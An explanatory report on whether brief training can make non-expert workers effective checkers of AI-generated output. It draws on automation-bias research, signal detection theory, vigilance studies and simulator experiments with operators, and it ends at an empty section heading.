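# Can brief training turn non-expert workers into effective checkers of AI output?

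## What checking AI output involves

Many employers and government offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, summarise files and answer questions from staff. Most of these systems use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent writing, which is sometimes false. Organisations therefore tend to have a person, the checker, decide whether an AI output is right before anyone uses it. Few checkers are AI specialists, so employers give them brief training, ranging from a few minutes' reading to about 20 hours of instruction. Much of it aims to teach AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them sensibly. Whether brief training can make someone good at catching an AI's mistakes depends partly on the training and partly on what the checking requires.

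Suppose a clerk in a benefits office must approve an AI-written letter to a claimant. The letter is clear, polite and correct except for the deadline for sending in proof of income. If the clerk misses the mistake, the claimant may send the papers late and lose a payment. The case is invented but plausible. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that US states are using AI in food aid and public health insurance, while advocates warn that there is little evidence of safeguards.

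*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions, all of which the clerk must meet to catch the date. The first is causal power, which here means the authority to hold the letter back or change it. The second is epistemic access, meaning access to the relevant facts, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts knowledge of the AI system itself among them. The third is self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention, and the fourth is fitting intentions, meaning a willingness to make the effort. A course can add to the clerk's knowledge and perhaps willingness, but it cannot give the clerk authority to stop a letter or ten more minutes per case. So a good course might not improve checking in an office that withholds those things.

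### Two kinds of non-expert

A "non-expert" here can be an AI novice, who knows little about how AI systems work and fail, or a subject novice, who lacks expert knowledge of the subject of the AI output. Many people are both. A benefits officer with twenty years' service who has never used a chatbot is an AI novice but a subject expert, while a new recruit with a computing degree may understand AI but be a subject novice.

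A course on AI can teach workers how models fail, but not the subject they are checking. A clerk who learns that language models state guesses with confidence has a reason to look harder at every date, but the course doesn't teach the clerk what deadline the benefit rules set. Brief training might therefore work only for people who already know their trade, and a single verdict on "non-experts" would hide that difference.

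Researchers often blur the two. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. They classed the participants in 20 of them as novices, and put subject experts and AI users together in one small category. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice on German used-car listings, took more care: its participants rated their familiarity with judging used-car prices and, separately, their familiarity with AI. (Both are self-ratings, so someone who feels at home with car prices may still be bad at judging them.)

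Real workers often fall between novice and expert. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits on the rules of SNAP, the US food-aid programme. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and their job is to help clients through a dozen or more programmes. Only 4% said they were very familiar with the material in the questions, so these professionals were also novices on many of the finer points.

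### Four kinds of error

AI errors can be classified by what the AI did. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, physicians who had tried an AI note-taker looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias. For a question about training, it is more useful to classify errors by what a person needs in order to notice them. Under that classification, the clerk's date could be wrong in four ways.

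The letter might contradict itself. For example, it might be dated 3 March, allow 30 days for a reply and then give 12 March as the deadline. Anyone who reads slowly and does the sum can see the inconsistency without knowing anything about benefits or AI.

Or the letter might say 12 March throughout while the case file says 12 April. Nothing in the text looks odd, but the clerk can check the date against the file. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known example from legal work, in which lawyers submitted a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers had legal training, but they also needed a reason to search for the cases, and then to carry out the search.

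A false claim is harder to catch when only subject knowledge exposes it. One question in the test by Gosciak and colleagues concerns a client who wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid for an elderly client but invalid for a client under 60 who is not legally disabled. An AI answer that allows it for a healthy 40-year-old reads well. The clerk could in principle look up the rule, but a clerk who does not know that age matters has no reason to do so.

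Last, the AI may leave something out. In 2024 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, piloted a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Specialists read every summary before caseworkers received it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A summary can omit an applicant's second arrest without containing a false sentence. To notice the gap, a caseworker must know what should be there or reread the transcript, which is the work the tool is meant to save. The pilot summaries also had no references to the transcript, and some users said this reduced the time they saved.

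Omissions, and errors that only someone with subject knowledge would spot, are subtle but not rare. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that omissions made up most of the errors. The AI left out 3.45% of transcript sentences, and 1.47% of the sentences in its notes were inventions. The inventions were more often dangerous, with 44% serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. An experiment that plants only invented references and clashing dates can therefore show a real benefit from training and still leave out a large share of the errors that checkers need to catch.

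The boundaries between the four kinds depend on what the checker has at hand. O'Kane and colleagues describe a speech-recognition system that turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one of at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would see the mistake at once, but a receptionist might need to play back the recording to find it. Some products delete recordings automatically, for good privacy reasons, and then only someone who knows the subject can catch the error.

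In the asylum tool's pilot, specialists checked the AI summaries before caseworkers received them, but that checking now falls almost entirely to ordinary caseworkers. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, and specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries between April and July, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Of 203 summaries that the Home Office did check, 45 (about 22%) failed, Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. These figures should be read with caution because the Open Rights Group campaigns against such tools, and the Home Office has not published its marking form, so a "fail" may not mean the same thing as a removal in the pilot.

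### How checkers go wrong

Knowing enough to see an error does not guarantee seeing it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without enough checking. Mosier and colleagues, in a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring, quotes, described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Two sorts of mistake follow from it. A commission error is acting on advice that is wrong, as when the clerk sends out the bad date. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it: the office software raises no alert about an absent payslip, so the clerk doesn't notice that the payslip is absent. (An omission in the AI's text is a different thing. It is a flaw in the output, whereas an omission error is a lapse by the person.)

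*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns prescribers about dangerous prescriptions. Correct support from the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert it should have given, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. It involves paying less attention to the whole system, whereas automation bias shows in how a person acts on a particular piece of advice. People are most prone to complacency when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. The two overlap considerably, and the review *Complacency and bias in human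 use of automation* (2010) traces both to attention. It also found both in novices and experts, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, and a remedy that supplies only knowledge may leave much of the problem unsolved.

Better AI does not necessarily make checking easier. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that as systems improve, their outputs become more convincing and their remaining errors harder to detect. A clerk who has approved 300 faultless letters will find it hard to catch a mistake in the next one.

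### Measuring both kinds of reliance

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe what people do, which may differ from how much they say they trust the system.

A study of training has to measure both, because the easiest way to reduce one is to increase the other. Suppose the clerk handles 100 letters, of which 10 contain an error, and before the course flags 4 of the bad letters and 5 of the 90 good ones. After the course the clerk flags 8 of the bad letters and 45 of the good ones. A study that counted only caught errors would report that the training had doubled the clerk's performance. The clerk may in fact have learned nothing except to be suspicious, and half the good letters now wait for a second look that they do not need. (Researchers have measures that separate skill at telling right from wrong from mere suspicion.)

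In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, the same group of people made both mistakes. It was a randomised trial, in which chance assigned 94 caseworkers to a treatment group that saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each multiple-choice question, and 31 to a control group that saw only the question. Because chance formed the groups, differences in skill or motivation should roughly even out, and a gap in results too large to be luck is then the effect of the suggestions. The control group got 49% of the answers right. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76%, a gain of 27 percentage points, or more than half in relative terms.

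On easy questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion gave the right answer about 30% of the time, compared with 75% in the control group, although this comparison covered only four questions. Many of them relied too much on the chatbot and gave up an answer they would probably have got right alone. But caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65% on hard questions, so they were also turning down good advice. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). A lecture on the dangers of trusting AI might have led them to get more easy questions right but also more hard ones wrong.

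It is also hard to measure how often people rely on AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that if a person already held the same view as the AI, nobody can tell from their answer whether they relied on it. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the AI's advice and record whether the person switches. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a step-by-step procedure of this kind. The design is sensible in a laboratory but doesn't match office work well, because a clerk normally sees the finished draft before forming a view. The clerk can also correct the date in a letter and keep the rest, which a count of "accepted" and "rejected" advice does not capture.

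The control group matters as much as the measure. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The staff rated it highly, and the work done with it was much better than the work in the agency's past records. But staff in the control group, who worked on the same test cases without the AI, did just as well. Without that comparison, the tool would have looked like a success. An ineffective AI course could look successful in the same way if it is judged by satisfaction forms or by comparing trainees with their own earlier work.

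No study has yet given ordinary workers brief training and tested them some time later on subtle errors in their own work, so any answer has to draw on several kinds of evidence that each cover only part of the question. Theory helps to identify which parts of checking a course could change at all. Laboratory experiments, some with operators of older automated systems and some with users of AI, can isolate a cause, but usually on tasks chosen for the participants. Field trials test short training across whole workforces, on real employees with their own habits. Evaluations of job retraining programmes (publicly funded courses, usually of weeks or months, that prepare people for a different job) show what far longer instruction achieves. Surveys and reported failures indicate what workers do when no researcher has set the task.

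## What training could change, in theory

A clerk who flags more bad letters after a course may have become better at spotting them, or merely more suspicious. Psychologists distinguish the two with signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people pick faint signals out of noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems.

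### Skill and suspicion

Suppose every output raises some doubt in the checker's mind. Wrong outputs tend to raise more doubt than right ones, but the two overlap, because some errors read smoothly and some correct outputs look odd. The checker flags an output when the doubt passes a threshold. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, draw this as two bell curves along a line, one for cases with a signal (here, an error) and one for cases without. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves. The threshold, written c, is a point on the line.

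Nobody can observe doubt directly, but two percentages are enough to estimate both quantities. They are the hit rate h, the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate f, the share of right outputs that the checker flags. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses to study when language models decide to act, are:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

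The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A checker with a d′ of 0 flags right and wrong outputs equally often and might as well toss a coin. A high c means that the checker needs a lot of doubt before flagging anything. (The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, which need not be true of real checkers.)

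Suppose a checker sees 1,000 outputs, 5% of which are wrong, and flags half of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The table compares this checker with the same person after either of two invented courses, one that mostly warns about AI and one that teaches something about spotting errors.

| | Before | After the warning course | After the skills course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 60% | 60% |
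| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 95 | about 238 | 95 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 21% | 11% | 24% |

Both courses raise the number of errors caught from 25 to 30, but the warning course also makes the checker worse at telling good letters from bad ones. If it had only lowered the checker's threshold for flagging a letter, a hit rate of 60% would have come with about 15% false alarms, but the false-alarm rate here is 25%. That could happen if the course taught a bad clue, such as treating a confident tone as a sign of error when correct letters sound just as confident. The benefits clerk shows the same pattern. After training, the clerk caught 8 bad letters in 10 instead of 4 but flagged half of the good ones, and d′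 fell from 1.34 to 0.84.

Even researchers have confused the two. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of research on people who keep watch for rare events, describes a 1961 symposium at which a participant reported that practice had raised hits and lowered false alarms. The participant thought the observers had become stricter, but the psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed. A stricter threshold lowers both hits and false alarms. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only when the two curves move apart, and that is the result to look for in a study of training.

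A short end-of-course quiz will rarely show whether training changed sensitivity or the threshold. If a trainee finds all five planted errors, the hit rate is 100% and its z-score is infinite. A common correction subtracts half an item, which lowers the rate to 90%, but the sensitivity estimate then depends heavily on the correction. Having very few false alarms is also a problem because, as Skinner and Giesbrecht point out, a loss of sensitivity then looks the same as a rise in the threshold. A useful test therefore needs plenty of correct outputs, including some odd enough to tempt people into flagging them.

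### When a correction helps

If the AI improves so that 1% of outputs are wrong instead of 5%, the first checker, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, catches 5 of the 10 errors and raises 99 false alarms. Only about 5% of the flagged outputs are wrong, so the checker will spend nearly all the follow-up time on letters that were fine.

Besides taking time, checking may introduce errors, since people who doubt a correct letter sometimes change it. Checking with correction reduces errors only if a flagged output is more likely to be wrong and get fixed than to be right and get spoiled. Suppose the first checker fixes 70% of the wrong outputs they flag and spoils 20% of the right ones. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the checker fixes 17.5 errors per 1,000 outputs and introduces 19, a net increase of 1.5. At these rates, more than 22% of flagged outputs must be wrong for checking to reduce errors,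 and only 21% of those the first checker flags are.

After the skills course, the checker fixes 21 errors and introduces 19, which turns a net loss into a small net gain. After the warning course, the checker also fixes 21 errors but introduces 47.5, leaving the office with 26.5 more errors than if nobody had checked. At an error rate of 1%, even the untrained checker adds about 16 errors.

These sums count every error as equal, although a clumsy rewording matters less than a missed deadline. They also depend on who makes the correction. If the clerk sends doubtful letters to a colleague who knows the rules and spoils almost none, false alarms only take up the colleague's time. A subject novice working alone is most likely to fail the test, because they may suspect the draft is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds something similar in a mathematical model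 of advice-taking, in which people with little ability to judge the advice can still do well by accepting it readily if the AI is more accurate than they are.

### The price of checking

Real checkers decide how carefully to look at each output, whereas the checker described so far looks at every output with the same care. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is often such a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking, or of doing the task themselves, against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. When checking an answer takes about as much work as producing one, many will just accept it. They are more likely to check when checking takes much less work than redoing the task, or when a right answer is worth more to them.

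Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in about a fifth of the mazes. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong answers on the largest ones, which were hard to solve alone. A written list of the same moves ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because it was tedious to follow. In a small exploratory study, the route changed colour where the AI had gone through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. On the largest mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

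All the participants had first practised with the AI and received feedback on their answers. Their over-reliance still varied with the effort and the reward, which is some evidence against the idea that it comes mainly from not understanding the system. But the maze task makes explanations look more useful than they may be in other work, because anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and the simulated AI always displayed its own mistake. A language model that gets a benefit rule wrong may give a justification that sounds reasonable.

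Comparing one date with the case file may take a clerk seconds, but looking for omissions in the summary of a 50-page interview means reading the interview. A course could make checking a little faster by teaching people to look first at dates, sums and names. It could also encourage checking by correcting the belief that the AI never errs, but teaching the true error rate might discourage it. At an error rate of 1% and a hit rate of 50%, a clerk must check an average of 200 letters to catch one mistake, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. Because the claimant, not the clerk, benefits from that work, a well-informed clerk with a heavy workload might reasonably decide to skim.

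### Rare errors and long shifts

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching displays on a screen missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with road hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

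The low-prevalence effect comes mostly from a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. There was no reliable evidence that the shift was smaller in radiologists and professional baggage screeners than in novices. The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, but the true average is probably below 1.8, since the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

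Such a shift can be reasonable. Suppose the first checker, after months of reading mostly correct letters, now flags 36% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. d′ is almost unchanged. At an error rate of 1%, the checker flags about 53 outputs per 1,000 instead of 104, and catches three or four errors instead of five. Many offices would accept missing more errors in exchange for fewer flags, but a claimant might not.

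Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every item whether they had been right, although trainers usually regard immediate feedback as good practice. Their explanation is that when targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback can have the opposite effect if targets are common for a while. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. It also increased false alarms. A course full of planted errors might work in the same way, by making people expect more errors, and the effect could fade once they see fewer errors in their ordinary work.

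A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are more common. An AI may make some mistake in one letter out of 20 but get the appeal deadline wrong in only one out of 1,000. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

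It is less clear how much of this applies to reading documents, because most of the experiments involve quick visual searches, and some of the misses may be slips of the hand. Misses fell readily when Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their responses. A clerk who spends two minutes on a letter has time to reconsider. But the clerk's mind can wander, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to this, based on a study of 60 volunteers.

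Attention also declines over a long watch, a problem researchers first studied in the Second World War. British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more of them as a flight went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that these airmen had extensive training and good reason to care. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a laboratory imitation of the job. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how people watched a clock hand move round in steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

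*The vigilance decrement* reports that Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline in vigilance. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. That is discouraging for any course whose main message is to stay alert.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many studies suggest that the threshold for reporting a signal rises, as it does with rare targets, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent work that adds lapses of attention. Tasks that are unusually hard on the senses or memory may also reduce sensitivity. Some experiments with complicated displays found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout, so a clerk reading varied letters may not follow Mackworth's curve.

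A 1981 study by Fisk and Schneider suggests that training can play a larger role. Participants did several hundred practice trials, until they detected the target automatically, and their performance then held steady throughout the monitoring session. It is hard to see what the clerk would practise in this way, because a wrong deadline looks like any other date and can be noticed only by comparing it with something else.

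### What carries over from a course to the job

Even a course that raises sensitivity does so on the examples it uses. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect of practising one task on performance at another, and they have doubted for more than a century that this effect is broad. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had five people practise marking every word that contained both e and s. Before and after the practice, they tested them on other pairs of letters, on misspelled words and on a sheet of random capitals. The gains carried over only in part, and more in speed than in accuracy. Accuracy improved most clearly with the pairs s–p and e–r, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice transfers through "identical elements", the parts that two tasks have in common.

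After about 250 minutes of marking English verbs, one of Thorndike and Woodworth's volunteers was much faster and made half as many errors. On other parts of speech, the same person was barely faster than before, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth warned against reading much into any one person's record, and their experiments were rough by modern standards. Still, the task was a kind of proofreading, which is closer to a clerk's work than watching a clock hand is.

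Later work on baggage screening fits the idea. In *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues gave people five sessions of looking for knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags. Participants' sensitivity rose, which was a real gain in skill. The gain came entirely from recognising knives better, because their scanning did not improve, and part of it was specific to the images they had practised on. In a 2023 randomised trial, *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, people practised holding back unwanted responses. They improved on a simple laboratory test of that ability but not on a more realistic test that required deciding whether to shoot.

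Courses that teach people about their own biases might apply more widely, because a bias can turn up in any subject, but the evidence is thin. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether the effects of such training lasted at least two weeks, and only one of them tested whether the effects carried over to different tasks. For automation bias, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

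If this is right, a general AI course should help most where the job overlaps with the lesson. An afternoon on how language models invent references teaches the clerk to look up the source, which works whenever there is a source to check. It should help with invented citations and with dates that contradict the case file. It should do little for errors that only subject knowledge exposes, such as the invalid travel deduction, because a general warning can only make the clerk more suspicious of every deduction, right or wrong. Practice on real benefit letters with planted mistakes is closer to the job and should transfer better, though perhaps mainly to the kinds of mistake that were planted.

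## Experiments with operators of automated systems

Psychologists first tested training against automation bias on tasks like those of pilots and control-room operators, who had to check the advice of automated systems long before office workers did. The systems in these experiments report problems and recommend actions, and the operator can compare each report with gauges or sensor readings on the same screen. This makes checking simpler than much of what the benefits clerk has to do, because the operator always has the facts within reach and has just learned to read them. If training has little effect in these experiments, a lack of facts is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

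### Briefings, orders and reminders

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early work in the 1990s with NASA, the US space and aviation agency. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, begins with an experiment on the size of the problem. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map, and reset gauges that strayed into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

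Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with about 84% for the others.

Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. On average, the students thought that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid and followed its mistakes anyway, so a lecture on its true error rate would, if anything, have given them a reason to check less. (Beliefs did matter to some extent. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors.)

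Skitka then tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another heard that they must. The third group also heard that they must, and that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, that this leads to omission and commission errors, and that there are ways to avoid each. For half of the students, the screen also showed the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

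Only the explanation helped. Students who heard it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. The on-screen reminder and a second crew member made no difference. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the experiment in a journal, they again concluded that training had reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

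The share of wrong instructions that students followed fell from 64% to 43% with a spoken briefing, which is a good result for such a simple measure. But the students flew straight after hearing it, and they still followed that many wrong instructions with the right answer on the screen. Skitka also counted errors but not how often students ignored correct instructions, so the briefing may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling good instructions from bad.

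It makes sense that omission errors would be harder to reduce. An operator given a wrong instruction about a gauge knows which gauge to check, but has to watch everything all the time to catch an unannounced event. A fact missing from an asylum summary is hard to spot for the same reason.

Professional pilots made errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of highly computerised aircraft through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but that comparison was post hoc, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable. This experiment gives employers little reason to expect that telling staff they are responsible for what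 they approve will be enough.

The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. People who misremember the evidence cannot reliably report how well they checked it, which is a problem for any course that measures its success by asking trainees a month later whether they now check more carefully.

### Practising with an aid that fails

A group led by the psychologist Dietrich Manzey in Berlin asked whether experiencing a failure would do more than hearing about one. They used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within safe limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and a diagnostic aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can accept the diagnosis or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent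 readings. Operators also have to record a reading every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random, so checking competes with other work.

The simulation hides each reading until the operator clicks on it, and hides it again after ten seconds, so the computer has a record of everything the operator looked at. For each fault, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify the diagnosis and calculated what share of them the operator opened before ordering the repair. An operator who opens two of the four necessary readings scores 0.5. A low score indicates complacency, without relying on what people say about their trust or their memory.

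In one experiment (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people trained with an automated diagnostic aid. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. Everyone then worked with an aid that was right for some time before it gave a wrong diagnosis. People who had seen failures in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but commission errors still occurred. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about 21% of the participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, and that these were generally people who had checked less throughout.

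In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey point out that people who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses checked more after an alarm, but monitored the plant no more than the others when no alarm had sounded. They had apparently learned that the aid's diagnoses could be wrong, but not that it could miss a fault. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner and colleagues ran a follow-up to test the effect of experiencing missed faults.

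Twenty-four engineering students took part in the experiment, and the analysis covered 23 because one had not followed the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults without the automated aid. On the second day, they learned to use the aid, and all of them heard that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then failed to flag two of the ten practice faults. The students listed the faults they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how they had done, so they learned of any fault they had missed. The other half practised with an aid that flagged all ten.

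Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. When it missed the tenth, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The practised group had also checked the plant more often in quiet periods, averaging 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the others.

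At the second missed alarm, the difference was gone. The practised group again missed 18%, but the other group now missed only 22%, having learned about as much from one real failure as the practised group had from training. They could learn this way because an undetected fault in the simulation soon drives the plant into a critical state, which operators can notice. If a benefits clerk approves a wrong deadline, the claimant may lose a payment months later, and the clerk may never hear of it. Planned practice with feedback could therefore be worth more in an office than in the simulated spacecraft, where operators could learn from the job itself.

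Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. At the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in each group. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings at earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who ordered the wrong repair. Making an omission error did not predict making a commission error, which suggests that the two are separate habits that need separate practice. However, each group had only about ten students, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

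Wrong advice may also be harder to deal with than no advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a reliable aid in another process-control simulation. The aid then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Accuracy fell in both cases, but much further when the advice was wrong. A polished letter with the wrong date is closer to wrong advice than to no advice, so the training effects on missed alarms are probably less relevant to the clerk than those on wrong advice.

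### One early mistake

The best evidence that failure experience can reduce commission errors comes from the larger experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 engineering students. *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's earlier account of the experiment, adds that the students first had to pass a test of finding faults without the aid. The researchers then told all of them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before making a mistake at the end.

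Nine of the 44 students who had received only the warning (20%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had also seen the early mistake (5%). The difference is seven people, but the students were randomly assigned to their groups, and a gap this large would be unlikely if the early mistake had no effect. Because both groups received the warning, the comparison measures the added effect of experiencing a mistake.

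Among the students who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen the early mistake opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the rest, and did not take reliably longer to decide. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the mistake and rose slowly over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept opening nearly all the readings they needed. A survey of trust shortly before the final mistake would therefore have wrongly suggested that the lesson was wearing off.

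Students who checked the right readings did not always notice what they showed. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked what the students had seen, four of the five could not report it correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was far too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". In an earlier experiment with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who accepted a wrong diagnosis had also looked at everything they needed. Those who caught the mistake had slowed down at the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis.

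This is a problem for courses that teach people to follow a checking procedure. The clerk can open the case file as instructed and still misread 12 April as 12 March, because that is the date in the draft letter. A log of opened files would show that the clerk had followed the procedure. Making people write down the date from the file before they see the draft might work better, but that would change the procedure rather than what the clerk knows.

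The earlier experiment also fits the view that people over-rely on automation because checking takes effort. All the students had received the training, and they opened over 90% of the essential readings overall. Their checking fell off mainly with complicated faults, where verifying the diagnosis took the most time because they had to intervene in the plant and wait to see what happened.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

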